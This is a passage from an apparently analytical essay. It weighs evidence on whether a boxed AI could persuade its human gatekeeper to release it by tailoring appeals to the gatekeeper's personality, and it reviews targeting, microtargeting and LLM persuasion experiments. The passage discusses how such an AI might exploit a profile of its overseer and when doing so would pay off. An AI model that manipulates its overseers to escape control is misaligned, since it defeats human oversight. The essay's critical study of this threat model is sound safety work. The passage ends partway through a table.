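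Estimates of the broad traits also reveal little about some of the narrower ones that would matter most to a persuader. Psychologists divide each Big Five trait into facets, such as cautiousness within conscientiousness and immoderation, or difficulty resisting temptation, within neuroticism. Park and colleagues compared their software's estimates with the results of a 336-question test that 348 people had taken. Estimated conscientiousness correlated with cautiousness at only 0.08, and estimated neuroticism with immoderation at only 0.10. An AI using these estimates would learn almost nothing about whether its gatekeeper was careful or easily tempted.

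Defenders of the rejoinder can reply that a superintelligence would not need personality scores. Psychologists invented the Big Five to summarize people in a form that other psychologists could use. An AI that had read everything its gatekeeper had written could predict directly from that text how the gatekeeper would react to a particular message.

Some evidence supports this reply. Kosinski and colleagues predicted politics and drug use directly from Likes, without estimating personality first. In Youyou's study, the software's personality judgments predicted outcomes such as substance use and physical health better than friends' judgments did, and for some outcomes better than people's own questionnaire scores. Online behaviour therefore contains useful information that a questionnaire misses. The language models in these tests, from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.5 Flash, are also well behind today's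 best. Some researchers have tried to predict people's answers with simulated copies of individuals instead of trait scores.

The modest correlations measure how well software can reproduce five questionnaire scores, which is a different task from finding an appeal that works, so they do not set an upper limit on what a superintelligence could learn from text. But discounting them for this reason also means discounting the best evidence that an AI could read its gatekeeper, which consists largely of such correlations. Software that predicts drug use from Likes also needs data on many people whose drug use researchers already know. To predict in the same way which message would persuade a particular person, an AI would need records of many people's responses to many different messages.

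## Whether advertising matched to personality changes what people do

Advertisers come closest to having such records, because they show different messages to millions of people and count who clicks and who buys. Some also match their messages to personality, as a boxed AI would, according to the rejoinder. In large field experiments, people shown matched advertisements have bought more often than people shown mismatched ones. But the difference was a few purchases per 100,000 people, and researchers disagree about whether the matching caused it.

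### Why a matched message might persuade better

In *Tailoring Persuasive Appeals to Recipients’ Personality Traits* (2012), Hirsh, Kang and Bodenhausen tested whether people prefer advertisements that suit their personality. They showed 324 people advertisements for a mobile phone, all with the same picture but each with a paragraph written for a different Big Five trait. The version for extraverts promised that they would always be "where the excitement is", and the version for neurotic people told them to "stay safe and secure". People rated an advertisement as more effective when it suited their own questionnaire scores (Association for Psychological Science, *Marketing Is More Effective When Targeted to Personality Profiles*).

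Hirsh and colleagues explain this by people's motives. Agreeable people, for example, tend to value belonging and harmony, so a phone advertised as a way to bring friends together offers them something they already want. Hirsh was struck by how many motives could make people want the same phone. An AI could likewise present opening the box as brave, kind or dutiful.

A matched message may also seem more relevant, which makes people pay closer attention, though this doesn't always help the persuader. In experiments published in 2005, Christian Wheeler, Richard Petty and George Bizer found that people examined arguments more carefully when the message fitted their image of themselves, so matching helped strong arguments more than weak ones. A gatekeeper who found the AI's case unusually relevant might look harder for its flaws.

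Another possibility is that a matched message is easier to take in, and people mistake that ease for a sign that the message is right. Matching would then help weak arguments too, which would make a gatekeeper easier to manipulate. Advertising experiments rarely show which explanation is correct, because they measure whether people respond and not why.

The phone experiment also measured only opinions about advertisements. Participants rated statements such as "I would purchase this product after seeing this advertisement" but did not have to buy a phone, and people may be poor judges of what would persuade them.

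### The Facebook campaigns

In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues ran three advertising campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people, most of them on Facebook, and measured what those people did.

Facebook let advertisers choose people by the pages they had liked, but not by personality. The researchers therefore used the myPersonality data to find the average personality of each page's followers. For a campaign by a British beauty retailer, they considered only pages with at least 400 followers in the data and a follower average close to the norm on every trait except extraversion. Among the pages that Facebook offered to advertisers, they then picked the eight with the most extraverted followers and the eight with the most introverted. Liking "Making People Laugh" put a woman in the extraverted audience,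 and liking "Stargate" put her in the introverted one.

One Like gives only a very rough profile of a person. On average, followers of the extraverted pages scored 0.54 standard deviations above the mean on extraversion, and followers of the introverted pages only 0.20 below it. If scores within each group follow a bell curve with the usual spread, about 71 percent of the first group were more extraverted than average, and about 58 percent of the second were less extraverted than average. The averages also came from American users, whereas the advertisements went to British women aged 18 to 40.

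Professional designers made five advertisements for each audience. One for extraverts read "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)", and one for introverts read "Beauty doesn't have to shout". The supplement to *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* reprints all ten slogans. A panel of 38 women rated the extraverts' advertisements as more extraverted than the introverts'. Each audience then saw both kinds of advertisement over seven days.

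A campaign for a crossword app used the same design with openness as the trait and the number of installs as the outcome. Its high-openness audience liked pages such as "Philosophy", and its low-openness audience liked pages such as "Farm Town".

| Audience | Advertisement made for | People reached | Clicks | Purchases or installs | Per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introverts (beauty) | Introverts | 762,197 | 2,637 | 121 | 15.9 |
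| Introverts (beauty) | Extraverts | 762,218 | 2,710 | 62 | 8.1 |
| Extraverts (beauty) | Extraverts | 814,308 | 2,573 | 117 | 14.4 |
| Extraverts (beauty) | Introverts | 791,270 | 2,426 | 90 | 11.4 |
| Low openness (crossword) | Low openness | 18,210 | 296 | 174 | 956 |
| Low openness (crossword) | High openness | 8,926 | 112 | 37 | 415 |
| High openness (crossword) | High openness | 29,277 | 427 | 140 | 478 |
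| High openness (crossword) | Low openness | 27,763 | 295 | 149 | 537 |

In the beauty campaign, people who saw matched advertisements were about one and a half times as likely to buy something as people who saw mismatched ones (odds ratio 1.54, 95 percent confidence interval 1.25 to 1.90). Purchases were rare in both groups, at 15.1 buyers per 100,000 people with matched advertisements and 9.8 with mismatched ones. The retailer would therefore have had to show about 19,000 people matched instead of mismatched advertisements to gain one extra sale. Matching could still be worthwhile, because advertising cost about £8 per sale with matched advertisements and £13 with mismatched ones.

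Matching made no difference to clicks in the beauty campaign, where about 0.33 percent of people clicked in either case. But 4.6 percent of those who clicked on a matched advertisement bought something, compared with 3.0 percent for mismatched ones. The effect seems to have come after people reached the shop. Perhaps matched slogans attracted more serious customers, or Facebook showed the two kinds of advertisement to different women.

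In the crossword campaign, matching was associated with more clicks (odds ratio 1.38) and more installs (1.31). The difference in installs came from the low-openness audience. People in the high-openness audience clicked more often on the advertisement made for them but installed the app slightly less often after seeing it. That drop in installs could easily have been chance.

The last campaign promoted a bubble-shooting game. The game company already advertised to fans of similar games, who were introverted on average. Its standard text began "Ready? FIRE!", and the researchers wrote a calmer version that offered a puzzle to wind down with after a hard day. The calmer text raised installs from 32 to 37 per 10,000 people. But the campaign had no extraverted audience for comparison, so the calmer text may have appealed more to people in general. The paper refers to supplementary evidence that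 general appeal doesn't fully explain the increase.

### The best advertisement for everybody

Comparing matched advertisements with mismatched ones overstates how useful personality would be to most persuaders, because nobody would deliberately show introverts an advertisement made for extraverts. A fairer test compares matched advertisements with the one that works best overall, which a persuader could use without knowing anyone's personality.

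In the beauty campaign, the introverts' advertisements did better overall. Based on the figures in the table, the retailer could have expected about 13.6 purchases per 100,000 people if it had shown everybody those advertisements. Matching produced 15.1, an improvement of 11 percent instead of 54. All of that improvement comes from the extraverts, who bought more after seeing the extraverts' advertisements, but that difference is not statistically significant by itself.

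In the crossword campaign, the low-openness advertisement had the higher install rate in both audiences, so showing it to everybody would have done at least as well as matching advertisements to personality.

In the table, the beauty campaign's matched advertisements led to 86 more purchases than its mismatched ones. If the retailer had instead chosen an advertisement at random for each person, half of them would have received a matched one anyway, so matching everyone would have added only about 42 purchases among the same 1.58 million people. The Washington Post (2018) called the effects of personality targeting small, but it reported that the campaign had gained about 100 purchases over advertising without targeting.

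The retailer could find its best general advertisement by testing several on thousands of customers, but a boxed AI may have only one gatekeeper and no chance to test anything. This difference favours the proponents, because a profile could be more useful to a persuader who doesn't know which general message works best. Even so, an AI trained on human writing would probably start with a good idea of what works on most people.

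### Who saw which advertisement

In 2018, Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson published a letter arguing that the campaigns were not properly randomized experiments. The researchers running the campaigns chose an audience for each advertisement, but Facebook's software determined which members of that audience saw it.

The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) explains how this happens. Advertisers bid to show a user an advertisement, but the highest bid does not always win, because the platform also considers the advertisement's content and how relevant it expects the user to find it. Advertisers cannot see how the platform calculates relevance. Braun and Schwartz (2021) use the term "divergent delivery" for the resulting difference in the mix of users who see each advertisement.

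Divergent delivery could create the appearance of a matching effect. Suppose that half of the introverted audience are keen buyers of cosmetics, who buy at a rate of 20 per 100,000, and the other half buy at a rate of 4 per 100,000, whichever advertisement they see. If Facebook's software showed the introverts' advertisement to a group that was three quarters keen buyers, that advertisement would produce 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 4 = 16 purchases per 100,000. If keen buyers made up only a quarter of the other advertisement's viewers, it would produce 8. Those are almost exactly the rates in the table, although in this example neither advertisement is more persuasive.

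Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's software was highly unlikely to explain their results. They had found that the matching effects remained after adjusting for age in the beauty campaign, and for age and gender in the crossword campaign. The pattern of results also gives them some support. To imitate matching in the beauty campaign, the software would have had to find keener buyers for the introverts' advertisement among introverts and for the extraverts' advertisement among extraverts. The example above also requires a strong skew. Divergent delivery could even have hidden part of a real effect, if the software had found the few introverts who liked the extraverts' advertisement.

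However, a system that looks for the users most likely to respond to each advertisement might well behave differently in different audiences. Adjusting for age and gender offers only weak protection against this, because the system can use far more information. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) later showed how hard such adjustments are. They took 663 large randomized experiments at Facebook, which had measured the true effects of advertisements, and tried to recover those effects without the randomization by adjusting for more than 5,000 characteristics of the users and the experiments.

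Neither of the two methods Gordon and colleagues used worked well. They measured each advertisement's effect as lift, the percentage by which it raised an outcome. The better method's typical error was 62 percentage points for the outcomes closest to a purchase and 115 points for those furthest from one. An error of 62 points could make an advertisement that raised sales by 20 percent appear to raise them by 82 percent. Gordon and colleagues compared people who had seen an advertisement with people who had not. Those two groups may differ more than the viewers of two similar advertisements do, so the errors in the beauty campaign may be smaller, but nobody knows by how much.

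The marketing researchers Byron Sharp, Nick Danenberg and Steven Bellman made a different criticism, summarized in the Ehrenberg-Bass Institute's *Advertising Got Micropersonal*. Few people clicked on any of the advertisements, and the highest click rate in the beauty campaign came from introverts who saw the extraverts' advertisements. Sharp doubts that the technology can target people effectively. He says that choosing customers by location is often enough, and that targeting by age, gender and interests adds only small gains.

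Matz and colleagues answered that psychological targeting produces robust effects. They have a point about the beauty campaign, because a retailer cares more about purchases than clicks. Introverts shown the extraverts' advertisements clicked often but bought only half as much as introverts shown their own. Still, Sharp's objection shows that matching doesn't reliably improve every response. Matching raised purchases but not clicks in the beauty campaign, and in the other campaign it raised clicks without clearly improving installs among high-openness people.

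The campaigns still show that an advertiser who matches ads to personality and uses Facebook's delivery system can sell more than one who mismatches them. The extra sales may come from the slogan persuading people or from the software finding people who were ready to buy. This distinction matters little to the advertiser but a great deal for the rejoinder, because a boxed AI cannot look for a more receptive gatekeeper.

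### Cambridge Analytica and the evidence from elections

Psychological targeting became famous through Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained Facebook data on tens of millions of people and worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The firm advertised that it could target voters by personality. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Michal Kosinski, one of the researchers behind the Facebook campaigns, believes such targeting can sway many people online. Kosinski did not work for the firm, and the research behind this view did not test the firm's advertisements.

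The UK Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, investigated the firm and reported to Parliament in October 2020 that it had mostly used well-known methods and widely available technology. Its models had some success in predicting the characteristics of people whose data was used to build them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some people inside the firm doubted that its methods were reliable. The investigation examined the use of personal data and did not measure whether any advertisement changed a vote, so it undermines the firm's boasts but doesn't prove that its advertisements had no effect.

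Aggarwal (2023) gives a better idea of what online political advertising can do. It reports an experiment with an $8.9 million campaign that spent eight months trying to turn about 2 million American voters against Trump in 2020. The campaign had no detectable effect on average turnout, but it raised turnout by an estimated 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and lowered it by an estimated 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. The difference between the two groups was only just statistically significant.

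This gives some support to proponents' distrust of averages, since the average effect of about zero seems to have combined opposite effects on different people. But those effects were small, even after eight months. The paper concludes that large digital campaigns in presidential elections probably have only modest effects of this kind.

PsyPost's *Digital voter suppression ads tied to lower election turnout* describes a study that linked lower turnout to personalized messages discouraging people from voting. That is closer to a change in behaviour that the voters might regret. But advertisers may target people who were already less likely to vote, so the link is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment would provide.

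### How much a longer profile helps a campaign

Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg, Luke Hewitt, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) avoided the problem of divergent delivery by testing political microtargeting in survey experiments, where they could randomly assign messages to participants. According to MIT News, the first phase involved more than 23,000 people and advertisements about two policies. The researchers used software to estimate from the responses which advertisements worked best on which kinds of people. They then used these estimates to choose advertisements for new participants, and compared the results with those of other methods, including showing everyone the advertisement that had done best overall.

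When all the advertisements aimed to change opinions on the same policy, microtargeting was on average at least 70 percent more persuasive than the alternatives, enough to turn a 3-point change into one of about 5 points. However, most of this advantage came from one of the two policies, and microtargeting helped less in a second study in which the software also chose which policy to talk about.

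This experiment is better evidence for the rejoinder than the beauty campaign, because the targeted messages had to beat a good general one. But MIT Sloan reports that combining characteristics such as ideology, age and moral values brought no further benefit over using one of them. Rand used "microtargeting" to mean targeting by several characteristics at once, and concluded, "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works".

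If the same were true of a gatekeeper, hiding one important fact about them might protect them almost as well as hiding their whole personality. But the experiment could have missed the benefits of a longer profile. Dividing people into five bands on each of three characteristics gives 125 kinds of person. If 23,000 participants were spread evenly, there would be 184 of each kind, and the software would have to divide these between two policies and then among many advertisements. That would leave too little data to learn precisely which advertisement suited each kind.

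The software also could choose only from existing advertisements. If a campaign has ten advertisements and none mentions fear of hospitals, knowing that a voter is afraid of hospitals cannot improve the choice. A persuader that writes its own messages could use that fact, so the result is stronger evidence of the limits of choosing among existing advertisements than of the limits of a profile.

Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, used a similar method during the 2020 presidential election, with a model that learned which of five anti-Biden advertisements to show to whom. In one subgroup, the advertisements it chose beat randomly chosen ones by 8.7 percentage points in making people dislike Biden and by 7.1 points on voting intention. These are large differences for political advertising. But a random choice includes weak advertisements, so some of the advantage may have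 come from avoiding those, which a campaign could do without targeting. Results for subgroups are also more likely to be due to chance, because researchers can examine many of them.

### Hundreds of other matching experiments

The Facebook campaigns are only a small part of the research on matching. *Appealing to motivation to change attitudes, intentions, and behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and Madzelan, 2022) combined 702 experimental tests of messages matched to people's motives. For example, a charity might tell people who want company that volunteers make friends, and people who want a better job that volunteers gain experience. On average, the matched messages were more persuasive. With so many tests, this conclusion does not depend on Facebook's delivery system or on one research group.

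Still, the average depends on what the matched messages were compared with. If a general message moves people 6 points, a matched one 7 and a mismatched one 4, then matching appears to add 3 points in an experiment that compares matched messages with mismatched ones. But a persuader who replaced the general message with the matched one would gain only 1 point. The other 2 points arise because the mismatched message does worse than the general one. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025) try to separate these two effects in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*.

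Those losses would matter to a boxed AI, because it could misread its gatekeeper and send the mismatched message by mistake. In the example above, it would gain 1 point when it was right and lose 2 when it was wrong, so it would have to be right more than two thirds of the time to do better than the general message. Most methods for judging personality from text place people in the correct half of the range for a trait less often than that.

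Studies of real political advertisements have also found an advantage for matching. Carrella and colleagues compared matched with unmatched advertisements as part of their research on warnings. They drew on 1,552 political messages that British Facebook users had seen between December 2019 and December 2021, and used software to estimate from each text how much it would appeal to people high in openness. These messages were not written as contrasting pairs for an experiment, so the advantage does not depend on exaggerated differences between them. But the researchers asked people how persuasive they found the messages, as Hirsh and colleagues had done, and did not observe how anyone voted.

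Health researchers have more evidence about behaviour. In 2007, Seth Noar, Christina Benac and Melissa Harris combined 57 studies of printed health advice tailored to its readers, often based on their existing habits and beliefs. The average correlation between receiving tailored material and changing behaviour was only 0.074. If half of all participants changed their behaviour, this would correspond to about 54 in 100 of those who received tailored material and 46 in 100 of the others. Many readers, unlike a gatekeeper asked to open the box, probably already thought they should do what the material recommended, such as eating better or going for medical tests.

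## Experiments in which personal data made language models more persuasive

A language model can write a new message for each person, unlike a campaign that picks from existing advertisements. Several research teams have given language models personal data and reported that the models' messages became more persuasive. But few of these experiments compared tailored and untailored messages from the same model. The best-known result, an increase of about 81 percent in the odds of agreement, comes from comparing a model that had personal data with humans who had none.

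### Advertisements written for one trait

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, tested messages by GPT-3 and ChatGPT in seven experiments with 1,788 people. They gave the models short instructions, such as to write an iPhone advertisement for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". In the first experiment, 120 people compared pairs of advertisements, one for each end of a trait, and filled in a Big Five questionnaire. The higher people scored on openness, conscientiousness or extraversion, the more they favoured the advertisement written for high scorers on that trait. Agreeableness made no significant difference.

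The researchers repeated this with 471 people. They told some participants that an AI had written the advertisements, and others that the AI had also tailored the advertisements to different personalities. Neither disclosure significantly changed the effect, so a gatekeeper might still prefer a tailored appeal after learning that it was tailored.

Other experiments covered sneakers, exercise and climate policy. For climate policy, ChatGPT wrote speeches for people who especially valued fairness, loyalty or another moral principle. Across all seven experiments, 30 of the 33 effects went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

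Most of these tests compared a message for one kind of person with a message for another, so, like the Facebook campaigns, they cannot show whether a tailored message beats a general one. The final experiment tested this with 297 returning participants, whose personalities the researchers had measured six to nine months earlier. For each person, ChatGPT wrote one advertisement for a weekend in Rome and one for Nike sneakers, both based on the person's most extreme trait. Participants rated these advertisements and a generic one for each product.

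People whose first Rome advertisement was personalized were willing to spend $117 more on the trip than people whose first one was generic (95 percent confidence interval, about $5 to $228). For the sneakers, the difference was $5 and not statistically significant. Matz and colleagues suggest that advertisements for a trip can be tailored more than advertisements for a shoe, since one can feature nightlife and another a weekend without plans.

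The researchers had first tried to give ChatGPT several traits at once. It wrote a separate sentence for each trait instead of a message for someone who was, for example, both open-minded and introverted, so they used only one trait. The experiment therefore shows little about what a model could do with a full profile.

It also measured only what people said they would pay. In another of the experiments, 320 people each saw one version of an iPhone advertisement and one of a climate speech. Matched versions got higher ratings but did not significantly raise the amounts people said they would spend or donate.

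### Political advertisements rewritten for openness

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, studied a single trait, openness, in four experiments with British participants. They used software to score how much each advertisement's text would appeal to open people, and a questionnaire to score the people. They then calculated how badly each advertisement suited each person:

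mismatch = |z(person's openness) − z(advertisement's openness)|

Here z means that the score is in standard deviations from the average, so a mismatch of 0 is a perfect fit.

The first two experiments used real political advertisements from Facebook, with 440 and about 800 participants. Each unit of mismatch lowered an advertisement's rated persuasiveness by 0.07 points in one and 0.08 in the other, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then used GPT-3 and ChatGPT to rewrite advertisements in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it. About 800 people rated each model's versions. Each unit of mismatch lowered the ratings by 0.01 points for GPT-3's versions, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and by 0.03 points for ChatGPT's, which was significant.

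Language models could therefore automate this kind of tailoring, but the effect was small. The two experiments with rewritten advertisements also had no untailored version for comparison.

Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects can matter in a close election. They calculate that removing a typical mismatch would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000. But they counted people as persuaded if their rating of the advertisement passed the middle of the scale, and they did not measure whether anyone's vote or political opinions changed.

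### What ratings of persuasiveness can show

These two groups of researchers relied largely on people's own judgements of how persuasive a message was. Simchon and colleagues defend this by citing a meta-analysis in which such ratings correlated with attitudes or intentions at 0.41. A correlation of that size accounts for only about 17 percent of the variation between people.

Even a high correlation could be misleading, because people who already support a cause may both praise its advertisements and intend to act on them, whether or not the advertisements changed anything. A persuader choosing between two messages needs to know whether the one with higher ratings changes more minds. Carrella and colleagues, who also used ratings, describe this objection and answer it with a long-term experiment on advertisements against vaping. The advertisements that people found more persuasive at the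 start were followed by lower susceptibility to vaping much later.

These findings may not hold for every kind of message. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a paper on chatbots that adapt to a user's bodily responses, cites experiments in which people talked with a chatbot about charitable giving. Changing the chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality altered people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change what they gave.

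Ratings are therefore reasonable evidence that a matched message appeals to its reader, but weak evidence of how much it would change the reader's beliefs, and even weaker evidence of what the reader would do.

### Ten-minute debates with GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) measured changes in people's opinions instead of asking them to rate messages. They recruited 900 Americans for 600 debates on 30 questions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5, then learned which side they had to argue. They had four minutes to make their case, three to answer their opponent's and three to conclude. Afterwards they rated the proposition again.

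In a two-by-two design, software randomly assigned each participant a human opponent or GPT-4, and randomly chose whether to give that opponent six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to "astutely use this information" to choose arguments that would persuade the other person. Each of the four combinations had 150 debates.

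Because participants argued for a randomly chosen side, the researchers reversed the scores of those who argued in favour. A higher score *A* then always meant more agreement with the opponent. For each cut-off *a* from 1 to 4, they calculated the odds of ending above it, taking the starting opinion into account:

odds = P(*A* after the debate > *a*) / P(*A* after the debate ≤ *a*)

The table shows how much higher or lower these odds were than after a debate with a human who had no facts.

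| Opponent | Six facts | Change in odds of greater agreement | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No | Baseline | |
| Human | Yes | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 | No | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

Only GPT-4 with the facts did significantly better than the baseline. The article also reports this result as a percentage: GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human 64.4 percent of the time, excluding cases where the two were equally persuasive. This is equivalent to the 81.2 percent increase, which is an odds ratio of 1.812, because 1.812/(1 + 1.812) = 0.644.

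People's opinions moved little. According to the study's working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), people who debated a human who had no personal data about them moved 0.22 points away from their opponent on average. Those who debated GPT-4 with that data moved 0.14 points towards it, which would be only about 3.5 points on a 100-point scale. Much of GPT-4's lead over humans therefore came from not pushing people further from its position.

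The working paper suggests that people partly persuaded themselves by writing their own arguments before they saw their opponent's. If so, a gatekeeper might gain some protection by writing out, before each conversation, the case for keeping the AI boxed.

Participants correctly identified GPT-4 as an AI in about three quarters of the debates, and people who believed they were facing an AI agreed more with their opponent. This was only a correlation, and people may have guessed that an opponent was an AI because it argued well. Still, the result is no evidence that recognizing the AI made people harder to persuade.

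On the ten questions about which Americans held the strongest opinions, GPT-4 with personal data had a 64.2 percent advantage over a human, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those questions made up only a third of the debates, and the confidence interval runs from −14.7 to +216.1 percent. The experiment therefore can't show whether strong opinions, such as a gatekeeper's commitment to keeping the AI in the box, protect people from an opponent that personalizes its arguments.

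### Why 81 percent is not the effect of personalization

The working paper covered the first 820 participants and gave slightly different increases of 81.7 percent for GPT-4 with the facts and 21.3 percent without them. The 81.7 percent figure became widely known, but both it and the published 81.2 percent combine the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the facts.

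The effect of the facts alone is the difference between GPT-4 with them and GPT-4 without them. Since both odds have the same baseline, dividing one ratio by the other gives the answer:

1.812 / 1.219 = 1.487

The facts therefore raised GPT-4's odds by about 49 percent. The working paper's figures give almost the same ratio (1.817/1.213 = 1.498). If 30 in 100 people ended up on GPT-4's side when it had no facts, a ratio of 1.487 would mean that about 39 in 100 did when it had them.

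Salvi and colleagues tested this difference directly. Both the working paper and the article originally reported it as statistically significant (P = 0.04) and concluded that personalized GPT-4 strongly outperformed the ordinary version. In September 2026 the researchers published an *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error. The correct value is P = 0.07, which means that if the facts made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7 times in 100. The confidence interval runs from a 2.9 percent decrease in the odds to a 127.6 percent increase. In the example above, between 29 and 49 people in 100 might have ended up on GPT-4's side.

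The corrected article says that this comparison cannot conclusively show a benefit from personalization, and urges caution about attributing GPT-4's success entirely to it. One result can fall just inside the threshold for significance and another well outside it without the two differing significantly from each other. So although GPT-4 beat humans significantly only when it had the personal facts, this doesn't establish that the facts made the difference.

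After the correction, the best estimate is still an increase of 49 percent, which would be a substantial effect for six facts that many strangers could guess. The experiment was too small to show reliably whether the facts helped. If the true increase were 49 percent, an experiment of this size would detect it slightly less than half the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take roughly 350 debates in each group instead of 150.

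The corrected article still says that GPT-4 used the facts more effectively than humans did. The facts raised GPT-4's odds by 49 percent and lowered the humans' by 16 percent. Judging by the published confidence intervals, the difference between these effects is borderline significant. The humans also had to read the facts and write their arguments in the same few minutes, so lack of time may have hindered them more than lack of skill.

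Some writers have mistaken the larger figure for the gain from personalization, probably encouraged by early publicity. *AI’s new power of persuasion*, an article from EPFL, the Swiss university where the study was done, correctly says that the comparison was with human debaters. But it also quotes Robert West, one of the researchers, who was "very surprised by the 82% number" and called the combination of Facebook Likes and a language model "Cambridge Analytica on steroids".

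The mistake has continued to appear since the correction. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) write in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* that personalization raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2 percent compared with a human who had no personal data. They give the right baseline, but personalization was not the only difference from it. When planning the size of their own experiment, they also describe the figure as an increase in the "probability" of persuasion. If 30 percent of people agreed at first, an 81.2 percent increase in probability would bring the share to 54 percent, but the same increase in odds would bring it to only 44 percent.

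The error could mislead anyone who relied on it to plan an experiment on personalization. With the conversion that Dalmiere and colleagues use, an odds ratio of 1.812 equals an effect of 0.33 standard deviations, and a ratio of 1.487 equals 0.22. Detecting the smaller effect would take more than twice as many participants.

*Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, another 2026 paper, attributes the 81.2 percent increase to GPT-4 with access to personal information but does not mention that the baseline was a human opponent. A reader would naturally assume the baseline was GPT-4 without the information.

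### How the facts might have helped

If the facts did help GPT-4, they probably changed what it argued more than how it wrote. Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in style between GPT-4 with the facts and without them. Both versions relied heavily on logic and factual knowledge, while humans told more stories and more often expressed support or appealed to what they had in common with their opponent. The researchers suspect that the facts affected which issues GPT-4 raised, which would be closer to choosing a relevant argument than to exploiting a hidden weakness.

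GPT-4's instructions also limited it to one or two sentences in each stage of the debate. If persuasion depends on finding the one claim that suits the listener, a profile should help most when messages are this short. The estimate of 49 percent fits this explanation, but Salvi and colleagues did not run the same comparison with long messages, where the profile should help less if the explanation is correct.

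### Appeals for money

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) ran two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans, to test whether personalization affects what people do with real money. Each participant saw six short social media posts, each asking for donations to a different cancer charity. Participants could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts, and humans wrote the other three.

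One post from each kind of writer was generic. Another was written for someone of the participant's age group, sex, political leaning and religiosity. The third was written for someone who differed on all four, so a religious, right-leaning older man might see a post meant for a young, left-leaning, nonreligious woman.

In the first experiment, personalized posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones. In the second, they raised an average of 13.7 percent of the bonus, compared with 11.1 percent for generic posts. That difference was statistically significant but amounts to about a quarter of a cent. Participants saw all six posts on one page, so part of the gain may have been diverted from the other charities.

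Caffier and colleagues think personalization worked better in the second experiment because its human writers addressed people like themselves, while the behavioural scientists and students in the first wrote for many different groups. This explanation applies only to the human-written posts, because both experiments used the same GPT-4.5 posts. The experiments found no significant difference in how much personalization helped each kind of post. Still, the figures of 13.7 and 11.1 percent are weaker evidence about language models than they first appear, because they combine human and GPT-4.5 posts.

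Posts written for the wrong person reduced donations in the first experiment, but when the researchers checked this using how donors had divided their money, the overall effect of personalization was only marginal (P = 0.07). In the second experiment, the wrong-person posts raised 11.0 percent of the bonus, about as much as the generic ones. The harm from a bad match is therefore uncertain, even though the researchers had made the match as bad as they could. An AI that misjudged one fact about its gatekeeper would usually make a smaller mistake than the mismatches tested here.

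The experiments also show that people's ratings don't always match their behaviour. In the second experiment, people rated GPT-4.5's personalized posts 4.93 out of 7 for persuasiveness on average and its generic posts 4.94, although personalized posts raised more money overall. They rated its wrong-person posts clearly lower, at 4.55, although wrong-person posts overall raised about as much as generic ones. Someone with only the ratings would conclude that personalization brought no benefit and that a bad match did harm, which is roughly the opposite of what the donations suggest.

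Caffier and colleagues advise charities to use generic appeals when their data may be wrong. A boxed AI whose profile of its gatekeeper may be wrong would have reason to do the same.

### From a questionnaire to a guessed profile

These experiments support a modest version of the rejoinder's second link, that an AI can use a profile to write a more persuasive message. Language models can use a short description of a person to write a message that the person tends to prefer to one written for somebody else. The evidence is mixed on whether such a message also works better than the model's general one. It did for the trip to Rome and in the second donation experiment, but not clearly for the sneakers, in the first donation experiment or in the debates.

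A model could have written better general messages than the ones used in these comparisons. Matz and colleagues simply asked ChatGPT to "Write a short ad for a weekend getaway to Rome". The gain over a strong general message may therefore be smaller than $117. Newer models would probably tailor messages better than ChatGPT did in 2023, but they would also write better general ones.

The models also received accurate data, because participants had supplied it themselves in questionnaires, whereas a boxed AI might have to guess. The personality scores that Matz and colleagues used for the Rome advertisements correlated at an average of 0.88 with scores from a new test. GPT-4's estimates from Facebook updates correlated with questionnaire scores at only 0.31, and estimates from a chatbot that acted as a helpful assistant correlated at 0.12. If the benefit of tailoring shrinks in proportion to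 the correlation, the $117 would fall to about $41 with the Facebook estimates and about $16 with the chatbot's.

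## Experiments in which personal data added little, and why results differ

In the largest experiments that compare tailored messages with good general ones, personal data makes language models only slightly more persuasive. The best estimate, from 76,977 participants, is a gain of less than half a percentage point. Smaller experiments have found both losses and larger gains. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers compared and how many people they tested.

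### Single messages written for one reader

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, collected ten facts about each of 8,587 Americans, including their age, occupation, religion and party. GPT-4 then wrote each person a message of about 200 words supporting a political position. The researchers had instructed it to use the facts to choose arguments, tone and style but never to mention them, so that readers would not notice the tailoring.

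Software randomly determined whether GPT-4 received correct facts about the reader, incorrect facts or none. A control group read no message. The table shows by how many points each kind of message raised support for the position, compared with the control group.

| Issue | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | No facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
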